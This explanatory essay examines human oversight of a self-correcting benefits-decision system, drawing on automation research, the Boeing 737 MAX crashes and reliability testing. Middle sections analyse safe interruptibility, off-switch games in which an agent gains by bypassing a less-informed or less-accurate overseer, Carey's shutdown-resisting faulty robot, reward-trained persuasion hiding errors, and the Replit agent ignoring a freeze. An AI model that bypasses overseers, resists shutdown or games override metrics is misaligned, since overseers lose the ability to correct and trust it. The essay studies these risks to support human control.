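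*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) provides evidence against the effect itself. In the study, 20 young adults looked for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. When only 2 per cent of the displays contained a tool, people missed 31 per cent of the tools, compared with 10 per cent when half the displays contained one. But half the participants had a key that let them take back their previous answer, and this group missed only 10 per cent of the rare tools. Many of the misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing "no" and realised a moment too late that they had seen a tool.

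Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect explained missed tumours, because their participants answered in under three seconds on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. They also cited a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and others that found no significant effect of rarity on radiologists' accuracy. The clinic results count against this view, but they can be reconciled with the laboratory study, which measured how well radiologists could tell diseased from healthy scans. That ability can stay the same while radiologists become more cautious about reporting disease.

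*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) also found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) called the effect particularly stubborn and cited studies that found it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. The evidence for some effect is fairly strong, but its size probably varies a lot between tasks.

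Fleck and Mitroff's results also show that review can be useful even when errors are rare. Participants who had no key for correcting their responses reported a non-existent tool in only 0.06 per cent of the displays that had none. Caseworkers with the same rates would fix 307 of the agency's 445 errors and create about six. But a hammer is easy to pick out among birds. Heart sounds are harder to judge, and the physicians listening to them overrode at least one good recommendation in ten. Review of a highly accurate system therefore works best when its errors are obvious. Fleck and Mitroff's experiment also suggests a simple precaution, which is to hold each letter for an hour so that a caseworker can undo a hasty click.

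An average error rate can hide very rare types of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Mitroff, one of the researchers, thinks people adjust to how often each item appears and pay less attention to the rarest. If software fixed nearly all misread payslips, caseworkers might stop looking for them, even if there were still hundreds of errors in total.

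One possible remedy is to plant wrong decisions among the real ones, though the agency would have to add about 617 a month to bring the error rate back to one in ten. Wolfe and other researchers later tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that only one worked, bursts of frequent targets with feedback. It also increased false alarms, which are the agency's bigger problem. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) names two other remedies in its title, but an agency could hardly base its reviews on giving staff false feedback. Planted errors may be more useful for measuring *h* than for raising it. Evans and colleagues suggest inserting mammograms as a routine audit, and a few dozen planted claims a month would give the agency a rough estimate of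 *h*.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described a similar problem in factories and power plants. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't automate. Self-correction extends this to repairing errors, since the software fixes the ones it can and leaves the rest to caseworkers.

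The operators also lose the practice that would prepare them for those tasks. Bainbridge argues that skills fade without use, and that useful knowledge of a process comes from controlling it and seeing the results. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may therefore perform like an inexperienced one when she has to take over. Bainbridge thought the operators of her time were relying on skills they had learned before automation, which their successors would not have. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes the same argument about professionals who supervise AI, such as a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts that software drafted. The commentary doesn't measure how much skill such people lose.

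Bainbridge suggests that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift. Caseworkers could similarly decide some claims from the original documents without seeing the software's answer. The agency needs a sample of such decisions anyway to estimate its error rate, so this would add little work.

Keeping watch is difficult even for someone with the right skills. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's 1950 research on vigilance, says that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. She adds that operators won't monitor a machine effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time, which researchers call complacency. A traditional remedy is to require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

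The half-hour limit probably matters more to someone supervising a software agent than to a caseworker, who opens one claim after another and has to act on each. Complacency could affect either. The World Economic Forum's article mentions flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55 per cent of the time when the automation was wrong, although they had the information to catch the mistake.

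Self-correction can also hide a growing fault. Bainbridge warns that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. Suppose the benefits software misreads a new payslip layout but always corrects the figure from tax records. Misread payslips could rise from ten a month to 500 without a caseworker seeing one. If the connection to the tax records then failed for a day, caseworkers who had never seen the problem would receive all of that day's misreadings uncorrected. The error log would contain evidence of the fault, but someone would have to count the corrections and set an alarm for unusual changes. Bainbridge recommends such an alarm and says that automatic systems should fail obviously.

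She goes further and calls the monitor's task impossible. If an organisation uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, she asks, how can a human decide whether the computer is right? Her claim seems too strong for a caseworker who has information the software lacks, but it applies to one who has only the documents the software has already read twice.

Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most training for the people who do. An agency may therefore not save on training when its software starts correcting itself.

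### How errors and corrections affect trust

A caseworker who trusts the system more will probably override it less often whether it is right or wrong, so *h* and *f* will both fall, and both will rise if she trusts it less. Self-correction could raise or lower her trust, because a log of corrections also shows her how often the software made a mistake.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that visible mistakes reduce trust. In its first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well business students would do. Beforehand, some saw a statistical model's predictions for 15 past applicants along with the actual results, some made their own predictions and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more applicants would depend on the model's predictions or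 their own.

In all five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model outperformed the human forecasters. But people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than a person. The researchers conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human who makes the same mistake. Bainbridge describes a plant where managers had to be present at night because operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

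People don't distrust algorithms in general. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019, *Algorithm appreciation*) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with findings of algorithm aversion if the aversion mostly develops after people see an algorithm make mistakes, as Dietvorst and colleagues propose. People might then trust an untested system too much at first and too little after a few conspicuous errors.

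Showing people the corrections might limit this loss. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people tend to think humans are better than algorithms at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who sees software correct its mistakes may stop believing that it can't learn, but she could also be misled. If the benefits software misread the same payslip layout every week and fixed each misreading from the tax records, its log would contain a long series of successful corrections, but the software would be no better at reading payslips.

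*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows under Epistemic Dependence* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI gains trust by visibly correcting someone else. The 157 participants played students planning a semester's courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser missed the problem at first. The adviser then found it by checking a rule book or asking an AI, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

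In a study by Kim and colleagues, an adviser's mistake lowered participants' trust in the adviser and their willingness to use the adviser again, even though it did no harm. But participants did not trust the AI significantly more when it had caught a mistake than when there had been none to catch. Whether the adviser had asked the AI for help or the AI had stepped in automatically also made no significant difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that the correction showed participants both that the process could recover from errors and that the adviser had needed correcting.

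The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting medium-sized effects, but it could have missed small ones. The AI was right every time it intervened, so the results don't show how people respond to an AI that sometimes makes wrong corrections. Participants couldn't check the advice, so they were more like benefit claimants than caseworkers.

Unlike that AI, a self-correcting system both makes the mistake and fixes it, so it both loses trust and gets any credit. If people responded as they did in this experiment, the loss would be larger than the credit, and a visible correction would leave the system less trusted than if it had been right the first time. That is a guess from a study of a different situation. Han and Ko (2025), whom Kim and colleagues cite, found a somewhat more hopeful pattern in AI-assisted advice, where conspicuous errors sharply reduced trust and later corrections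 partly repaired it.

Being able to override a system may protect trust more reliably than self-correction does. In the first experiment of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 288 people predicted high-school students' ranks on a mathematics test, on a scale from 0 to 100. They learned that a statistical model was off by 17.5 points on average. When people couldn't change the model's predictions, 32 per cent chose to use it, compared with 76 per cent of those who could adjust each prediction by up to ten points. Those who chose the adjustable model changed its predictions by an average of only 4.7 points.

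In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to how many people chose the model. People who could adjust its predictions were also more tolerant of its errors and kept their confidence in it afterwards. This helped in the experiments because people predicted more accurately when they relied on the model. At the benefits agency, however, the override button might make caseworkers more tolerant of the errors they are there to catch, even if they hardly ever use it.

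### Trust felt and trust warranted

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, a state of mind, from reliance, something a person does. A caseworker may distrust the software and still accept its decision because she has 60 more claims to get through. The paper calls it overreliance when someone relies on a system more than its capabilities warrant.

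Kim and colleagues measured trust by asking people to rate the adviser and the AI. Dietvorst and colleagues measured reliance by letting people choose whose predictions would determine their pay. Dietvorst and colleagues could call avoiding the model a mistake only because they knew how accurate it was. The agency has no accuracy figure for a system it hasn't fully tested. A caseworker may become more confident in the software after reading about 645 corrections, but the trust it deserves depends on the errors that remain.

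The agency would therefore learn little about whether caseworkers should trust the system by asking them whether they do. It would learn more by comparing how often they override planted errors with how often they override decisions that someone has independently confirmed. If the two rates are about the same, the caseworkers can't tell good decisions from bad ones.

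## When an override meets the system's own correction

The benefits software refuses a claim on Monday because the claimant's stated income doesn't match her tax record. A caseworker phones the employer, learns that the claimant lost her job in the spring, and changes the refusal to an approval. That night the software runs a routine check of recent decisions, finds that the approval doesn't match the tax record, and changes it back. The claimant gets a refusal letter even though the caseworker's override and the software's check both worked as designed.

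The agency can prevent this by deciding in advance whether the caseworker or the software prevails. Under the simplest rule, the caseworker always does. Once they have decided, the software may flag the decision but may not block or change it. Another rule sets a safety limit, a narrow set of conditions in which the software may block or replace what a person does. For example, it might hold back any monthly payment of £50,000, whoever approved it, because someone has probably misplaced a decimal point. If the agency chooses no rule, the most recent decision will probably stand by default. This favours the software, which can easily repeat its check every night, while the caseworker has other claims to read.

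Letting the human always prevail isn't necessarily the most accurate rule. In the earlier example, caseworkers made 1,050 overrides, of which 450 were wrong, and left 850 errors. If the nightly check undid 300 of the wrong overrides and 200 of the right ones, errors would fall to 750. To do that, the check would need information that separates right overrides from wrong ones. A check that only repeated the original comparison with the tax record might undo all 1,050, which would bring back the original 1,000 errors.

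### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two air crashes show how dangerous the default rule can be. Boeing gave its 737 MAX larger engines than earlier models had, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail. MCAS acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and a sensor showed too high an angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air).

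The pilots could stop or reverse this movement at any time with switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS would lower the nose again five seconds later, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a US National Transportation Safety Board report that draws on preliminary findings from both crashes.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. The crew raised it, and about five seconds later MCAS lowered it again. The crew then extended the flaps for nearly two minutes. After they retracted them, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, though not fully in the last few cases, and the aircraft crashed into the Java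 Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

MCAS was correcting an excessive angle of attack that existed only in its sensor reading. The pilots' repeated resistance was good evidence that the reading was wrong, but MCAS had no way to use that evidence and kept correcting because the reading was still too high.

A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. Their captain overrode the system with a pair of cutout switches that disconnected the electric motor driving the stabilizer. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again, and the crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight. The aircraft's log did not record the use of this procedure, so the next crew had no record that it had worked. The Indonesian investigators' final report, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*,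 lists the missing log entry among the contributing factors.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board, even though the crew had apparently used the cutout switches after MCAS acted twice. The stabilizer was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold the aircraft level. The flight recorder shows that the pilots made two brief electric adjustments to the stabilizer about half a minute before the crash, which suggests that the switches were back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later.

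American regulations required that pilots be able to make an "initial counteraction" to such a failure without exceptional skill or strength, and the Lion Air crew did so more than 20 times. When Boeing assessed how serious the failure would be, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise it and follow a procedure they knew. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor, which on the real flights also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights responded differently from how Boeing had assumed they would. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that the Indonesian investigation blamed design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, and found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when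 MCAS malfunctioned.

The aviation blog Air101 (2019) describes two changes that an American regulator presented to Congress. MCAS would not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and it could operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. Comparing the sensors gives the software a way to detect a false reading. Limiting MCAS to one activation lets the pilots prevail, because they no longer have to counter it every few seconds. The benefits agency could similarly let the nightly check query an override once, then require the check to wait for a person.

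### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

In some cases the system should take over from the person. American fighter aircraft carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which compares the aircraft's position and performance with stored terrain data. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the system warns the pilot if it predicts a crash, flies the aircraft up and away from the ground if the pilot doesn't respond, and returns control once the path is safe. Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article, adds that the system works even if the pilot is unconscious and that a conscious pilot can override it.

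The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory helped develop the system. Its page is undated, so the total may now be higher. Flying into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of pilot deaths in the F-16, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). Air Combat Command reports that tests before the Air Force installed the system recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in April 2026, according to a caption on Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

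A count of saves leaves out needless recoveries and any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it can't confirm the laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. Counting a save also requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system, although there is less doubt about this when an aircraft is heading into a hillside than in most interventions.

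The table compares the two systems:

| | MCAS as first delivered | MCAS with the 2019 changes | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One angle-of-attack sensor | Two sensors that roughly agree | Terrain data, navigation and aircraft performance |
| Trigger | A high reading | A high reading | A predicted crash |
| If the pilot objects | The pilot prevails for five seconds | The pilot prevails until someone resolves the problem | The pilot prevails |

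Auto GCAS takes over only when a pilot is about to do something he almost certainly doesn't intend and there may be no time to ask him. A high angle of attack is a much weaker sign of pilot error than an imminent crash. At the benefits agency, a payment of £50,000 is like the imminent crash, because no caseworker would want to make it. A mismatch with a tax record is weaker evidence of a mistake, because many honest claimants have changed jobs or lost one.

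### When overrides become training data

An agency could reduce such conflicts by retraining the software on its caseworkers' overrides, but the software could then learn the caseworkers' mistakes too. When caseworkers reviewed the self-correcting software, they raised its errors from 445 to 656 in 10,000 decisions. Software that learned to reproduce the reviewed decisions exactly would make the same 656 errors by itself.

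Retraining doesn't usually copy every decision, and mistakes that follow no pattern may partly cancel out. Systematic mistakes are more harmful. If caseworkers tend to refuse people with irregular incomes, the software can learn to refuse them too. The caseworkers will then have no reason to override those refusals, and the disagreements that might have alerted an analyst will no longer appear in the log.

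Rewarding the software for being overridden less often is also risky, because overrides can become rarer without decisions improving. Suppose the software starts giving a longer, more confident explanation with each decision, and caseworkers respond by overriding 40 per cent of its wrong decisions instead of 60, and 3 per cent of its right ones instead of 5. Overrides fall from 1,050 to 670. A manager who tracked only that number would see an improvement of more than a third, but the errors left after review would rise from 850 to 870.

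This can happen without the software intending to deceive anyone. Training reinforces whatever is rewarded, and a persuasive explanation is rewarded as surely as a correct decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lang and others, which showed that when human raters can't see everything relevant, training on their feedback can produce work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

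The agency can reduce both risks by retraining and rewarding the software using samples of independently decided claims, including some that nobody overrode, instead of the overrides themselves. The software then has fewer examples to learn from, but they are more likely to be right.

### How interruptions bias learning

Overrides can affect learning even when nobody uses them as examples. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this effect in reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. It describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside, a more important job, for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and a human then has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, which earns nothing.

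If we ignore the time it takes to go out, the robot gets an average reward of 0.5 from carrying boxes and 0.6 from sorting, so it will learn to stay inside. The operator only wanted to keep it dry, but her interventions teach it to avoid the more important job.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that trying to solve the problem by deleting the interrupted trips from the robot's experience is likely to introduce another bias. In the warehouse, the robot's remaining experience would contain only dry trips. An agency that dropped overridden claims from its training data would likewise be left with an unrepresentative set of claims.

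Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. Whenever the operator presses the button, the robot follows a second set of instructions, such as "stop moving". They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns to act as well as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again. Such an agent has no learned reason to avoid or seek out the button.

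Two standard learning methods differ in this respect. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table *Q* with an estimated value for each action in each situation. After every step, they move the value of the action just taken towards a target. If *r* is the reward received, *s*′ the new situation and *γ* a discount on future rewards, the targets are:

- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* × the value of the best available action in *s*′
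- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* × the value of the action that the agent actually takes in *s*′

Suppose the robot has just stepped outside, which earns no reward in itself, and its table assigns a value of 1 to carrying a box and 0 to shutting down. Without discounting, Q-learning's target for stepping outside is 1 whether or not the operator intervenes, because carrying a box is still the best available action. Sarsa's target is 1 on dry days and 0 on wet days, an average of 0.5, so Sarsa learns to stay inside.

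Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions and that Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, an agent can earn a discounted total of 2 by going to a place where it might be interrupted, if nobody interrupts it, compared with 1.8 for staying away. If interruptions happen at least half the time, the value of going falls below 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account then stays away, which prevents it from being interrupted.

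Sarsa needs only a small change. When the operator interrupts, the modified version, Safe Sarsa, calculates its target from an action the agent would have chosen itself, not the one it was forced to take.

The proof requires the button to fail sometimes. If the operator could always stop the agent in some situation, the agent might never learn what it can achieve there. One of the schedules in the paper allows the button to fail with a probability of up to 1/√*n* on the *n*th visit to a situation, which is at most one press in ten after 100 visits and one in 100 after 10,000. A designer can choose a lower failure rate, but the agent would probably learn more slowly. For a dangerous machine, she would presumably choose a reliable button over the proof's guarantee.

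Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether every learning method can easily be made safely interruptible. They mention policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly instead of learning a table of values. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models with rewards, so the guarantee for Q-learning may not carry over to software agents built on these models. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn at the same time.

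The warehouse example assumes that the reward is correct and that the operator intervenes for reasons unrelated to the quality of the robot's work, so the robot has nothing to learn from her. But when a caseworker overrides a refusal because the software misread a payslip, the software should learn from that, though not if she stops it only because the office is closing. The log must therefore record why someone intervened, or the agency can't tell which overrides should affect learning.

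### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility removes a reason to resist an override. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would have a positive reason to accept one. In the paper's model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't certain what that is.

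Suppose a software agent plans to merge two claimants' records because they seem to belong to the same person. The merger is worth +1 if they do and −2 if they don't. The agent estimates a 0.8 probability that they do.

If the agent acts at once, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If it switches itself off, its payoff is 0. If it waits for an overseer who is always right, she allows the good mergers and stops the bad ones, so its expected payoff is 0.8. Waiting is better because her answer gives the agent information it lacks.

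Now suppose that the overseer is right only with probability *p*, whether the merger is good or bad. She allows a good merger with probability *p* and a bad one with probability 1 − *p*, so waiting is worth

0.8*p* − 0.4(1 − *p*) = 1.2*p* − 0.4.

This exceeds 0.4 only if *p* is greater than two thirds. An agent that cared only about the human's interests would bypass an overseer who was right 60 per cent of the time.

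Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also consider a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. This assumption is more favourable to the overseer than a fixed *p*. In one version of their formula, she would wrongly block 27 per cent of the good mergers but allow only 12 per cent of the bad ones, and waiting would be worth about 0.54, which is still better than acting at once.

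The robot has to treat the human's decision as evidence about what is good for her. If it treats that decision as a random event, it never does better by waiting than by choosing the best action on its own. MCAS was a much simpler system, with no model of what its pilots wanted, but their commands likewise had no effect on how it assessed the situation.

### Why confidence weakens deference

The agent has less reason to wait as it becomes more certain that the merger is good. If *q* is the probability it assigns to the merger being good, acting at once is worth 3*q* − 2, and waiting is better only if *p* is greater than *q*/(2 − *q*). This threshold applies when *q* is at least two thirds, since below that switching itself off is better than acting.

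| Agent's confidence (*q*) | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect overseer | Accuracy an overseer needs (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 67% |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 82% |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 98% |

Self-correction can move an agent down this table. An agent that drafts a merger, checks it and finds nothing wrong may raise its confidence from 80 to 95 per cent. It is then no longer worth waiting for an overseer who is right 85 per cent of the time.

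If the new confidence is justified, the agent serves people better by going ahead. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the agent may have learned nothing from the check. If it still proposes bad mergers 20 per cent of the time, acting at once is worth 0.4, whereas waiting for the overseer is worth 0.62. Lee's experiment with exam answers showed that such a gap between confidence and accuracy is possible.

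A designer can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that is too unsure will ask about everything and do little useful work. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also stresses this trade-off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human's judgement is imperfect, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The agent therefore needs the right amount of uncertainty, which is hard to establish in an untested system.

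The model is also limited to a single decision, and the human's response is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed from those sources, and then decide for itself.

### Carey's objection

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this kind of deference depends on the part of the system most likely to need correcting. Researchers call a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" (quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, 2020). The robot in the off-switch game cooperates in this way only if it starts with sound beliefs about human interests.

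Carey demonstrates this with a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 half the time and −50 the other half, depending on what the human wants. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot values the harmful outcome at +54 instead of −50. In the 5 per cent of cases where the risky action is harmful and the robot has this error, it takes the action whatever the human recommends. These cases contribute −2.5 to the expected value, and since no outcome is worth more than 2 to the human, no instructions from the human can make the robot worth using.

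Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. The faulty robot is uncertain about what the human wants, as the theory recommends, but every possibility it considers contains the sign error. By its calculation, shutting down would lose 54 in value. Having the robot check its own reasoning wouldn't help either, because it would judge the result by the same faulty values.

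Carey next makes the robot always shut down on command. The human can now tell it to take the safe action and then order a shutdown if it doesn't. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, which gives an average of 0.9.

If the robot gets a large reward for shutting down, even the working version will shut down and achieve nothing. A reward exactly equal to what it would otherwise have earned removes its reason to resist a command that has already arrived. But the robot would still avoid situations in which the command works if it could gain even a little by doing so, for instance by using the shutdown button's parts for something else.

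Carey argues for a small, simple module that watches for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system. Engineers could check such a module rigorously, but could hardly verify all the system's beliefs and values. The system should have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't supply one. He chose his numbers to make the point, and a real fault might be rarer or less harmful. His argument doesn't depend on them, because people want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong.

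### When the overseer sees less than the system

Even a system with no such fault can have a reason to bypass a rational human who shares its goals. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the system knows. In their example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is of an older or newer type, and she doesn't. The four combinations are equally likely and have these values if the code runs:

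| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can rely only on her version number. Code run on version 1.0 is worth −1 on average, so she refuses it. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so she agrees. The expected value over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. The human still agrees only on version 2.0. The expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, because they gain the 3 that she would have refused. When the assistant asks, she can also infer that the code is newer.

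Giving the human more information can backfire by reducing how often she gets to decide. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks her. If she can see the whole number, the best arrangement is for it to ask about only one type of code. The expected value rises from 1 to 4/3, so both of them are better off.

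Garber and colleagues show that always deferring is optimal again if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. A message that conveys only part of this can reduce deference. This is a reason for the benefits agency to show caseworkers the payslip and the tax record, not just a summary. The result shows what is possible in a simplified game where asking carries no penalty and the human always reasons correctly. It doesn't show how often real assistants would have an incentive not to defer.

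### Deference as a fixed rule

In these games, the system defers when it calculates that deferring is worthwhile. A designer can instead make deference a fixed rule, so that the system stops when an authorised person tells it to, whatever it calculates. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) does something similar for a system that learns to care for others, keeping the switch outside the learned function.

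A fixed rule that makes the agent wait can do worse than letting it act at once. Suppose the agent is 95 per cent confident in its mergers and the overseer is right 85 per cent of the time. If the agent's confidence is justified, acting at once is worth 0.85 and waiting about 0.79, so the rule loses about 0.06 per merger. If the agent is really right only 80 per cent of the time, the rule gains 0.22. The rule is therefore better on average if the chance that the agent is this overconfident is more than about one in five. For an untested system, nobody has the evidence to rule that out. If a bad merger were worse than −2, the rule would be better at an even lower chance of overconfidence.

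The rule also has to bind the parts of the system that take actions. In the Replit case, Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, because the coding agent could still write to the live database. Removing the agent's write permission would have enforced the freeze without relying on the agent's judgement.

At the benefits agency, a caseworker's override would lock the claim against further automatic changes. The nightly check could still compare the approval with the tax record and send any mismatch to a second caseworker, who would see the first one's note about the phone call. The software could still hold a £50,000 payment until someone confirmed the amount, since a short delay does little harm compared with the mistake it might prevent.

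## What a record of corrected errors proves about an untested system

The benefits agency's log shows 645 changed decisions a month, of which 600 corrected an error. Those 600 repairs are weak evidence that the system is fit to rely on, because they give little indication of how many errors remain. The log would show the same 600 repairs if the software made 1,000 wrong decisions and fixed 60 per cent of them, leaving 400, or if it made 6,000 and fixed only 10 per cent, leaving 5,400.

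Someone has to check decisions after the software has finished correcting them to find the errors that remain. Engineers who assess nuclear safety systems and self-driving vehicles have worked out how much a record of such checks proves, and how much of it still applies after the software changes.

### What a run without failures shows

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails on a single case drawn from its normal use. For the benefits software, a case is a claim, and a failure is a decision that is still wrong after self-correction.

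Suppose the agency wants to show that this probability is below one in 1,000. Someone independently checks *n* decisions and finds them all right. A system that failed on exactly one claim in 1,000 would get each claim right with probability 0.999, and all *n* of them right with probability 0.999^*n*. That is 37 per cent for 1,000 claims and 5 per cent for about 3,000. To bring it down to 1 per cent, the agency needs

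*n* = ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,600.

A system that fails on average once in 1,000 claims has about a 1 per cent chance of handling 4,600 claims without a failure, and a worse system has a smaller chance. After about 4,600 claims without a failure, the agency can therefore say with 99 per cent confidence that the probability of failure is below one in 1,000. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, puts the figure at 4,602 claims.

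If the checker finds one failure, the agency has to add the probability of exactly one failure, *n* × 0.001 × 0.999^(*n* − 1), and needs more cases to bring the total back down. The same method gives these approximate requirements:

| Failures found | Cases needed for 95% confidence | Cases needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 6,640 |
| 2 | 6,290 | 8,400 |

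"99 per cent confidence" means that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of passing, not that a system which passed has a 99 per cent chance of being good. Suppose that, of 1,000 candidate systems, 10 never fail and 990 fail on one claim in 1,000. All 10 perfect systems would pass the 4,600-claim test, but so would about 10 of the others, so a system that passed would have only about an even chance of being one of the good ones.

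The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every failure and that the cases represent normal use, as Bishop and colleagues point out. An agency that relied on complaints and appeals to find errors would break the first assumption. If only 15 per cent of wrong decisions were discovered, 4,600 claims without a known error would support a limit of about one in 150. The agency would also have to know the 15 per cent figure, which it can't get from complaints. Even a complete count can mislead a cautious assessor if the record omits the type of each failure.

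Cases may also fail together. If the software misreads a firm's payslip layout, it will misread it for everyone at that firm, so 4,600 claims from 50 employers are much weaker evidence than 4,600 unrelated ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that assuming independence sometimes does no harm and sometimes makes a claim too optimistic. In some of its scenarios, a clean record even gives less confidence than a record with a few failures. A possible explanation is that a very long run without failures may itself suggest that the cases were too alike to test much.

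A failure rate of one in 1,000 is a modest target by the standards of safety engineering, but it can still be hard to justify. When British regulators considered the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, its protection software was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the software had an independent, simpler hardware backup that could support a stronger reliability claim. The regulators accepted the revised figure based on the quality of the development process and extensive analysis of the code. Statistical testing supported it only after the reactor was licensed.

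### What the assessor believed beforehand

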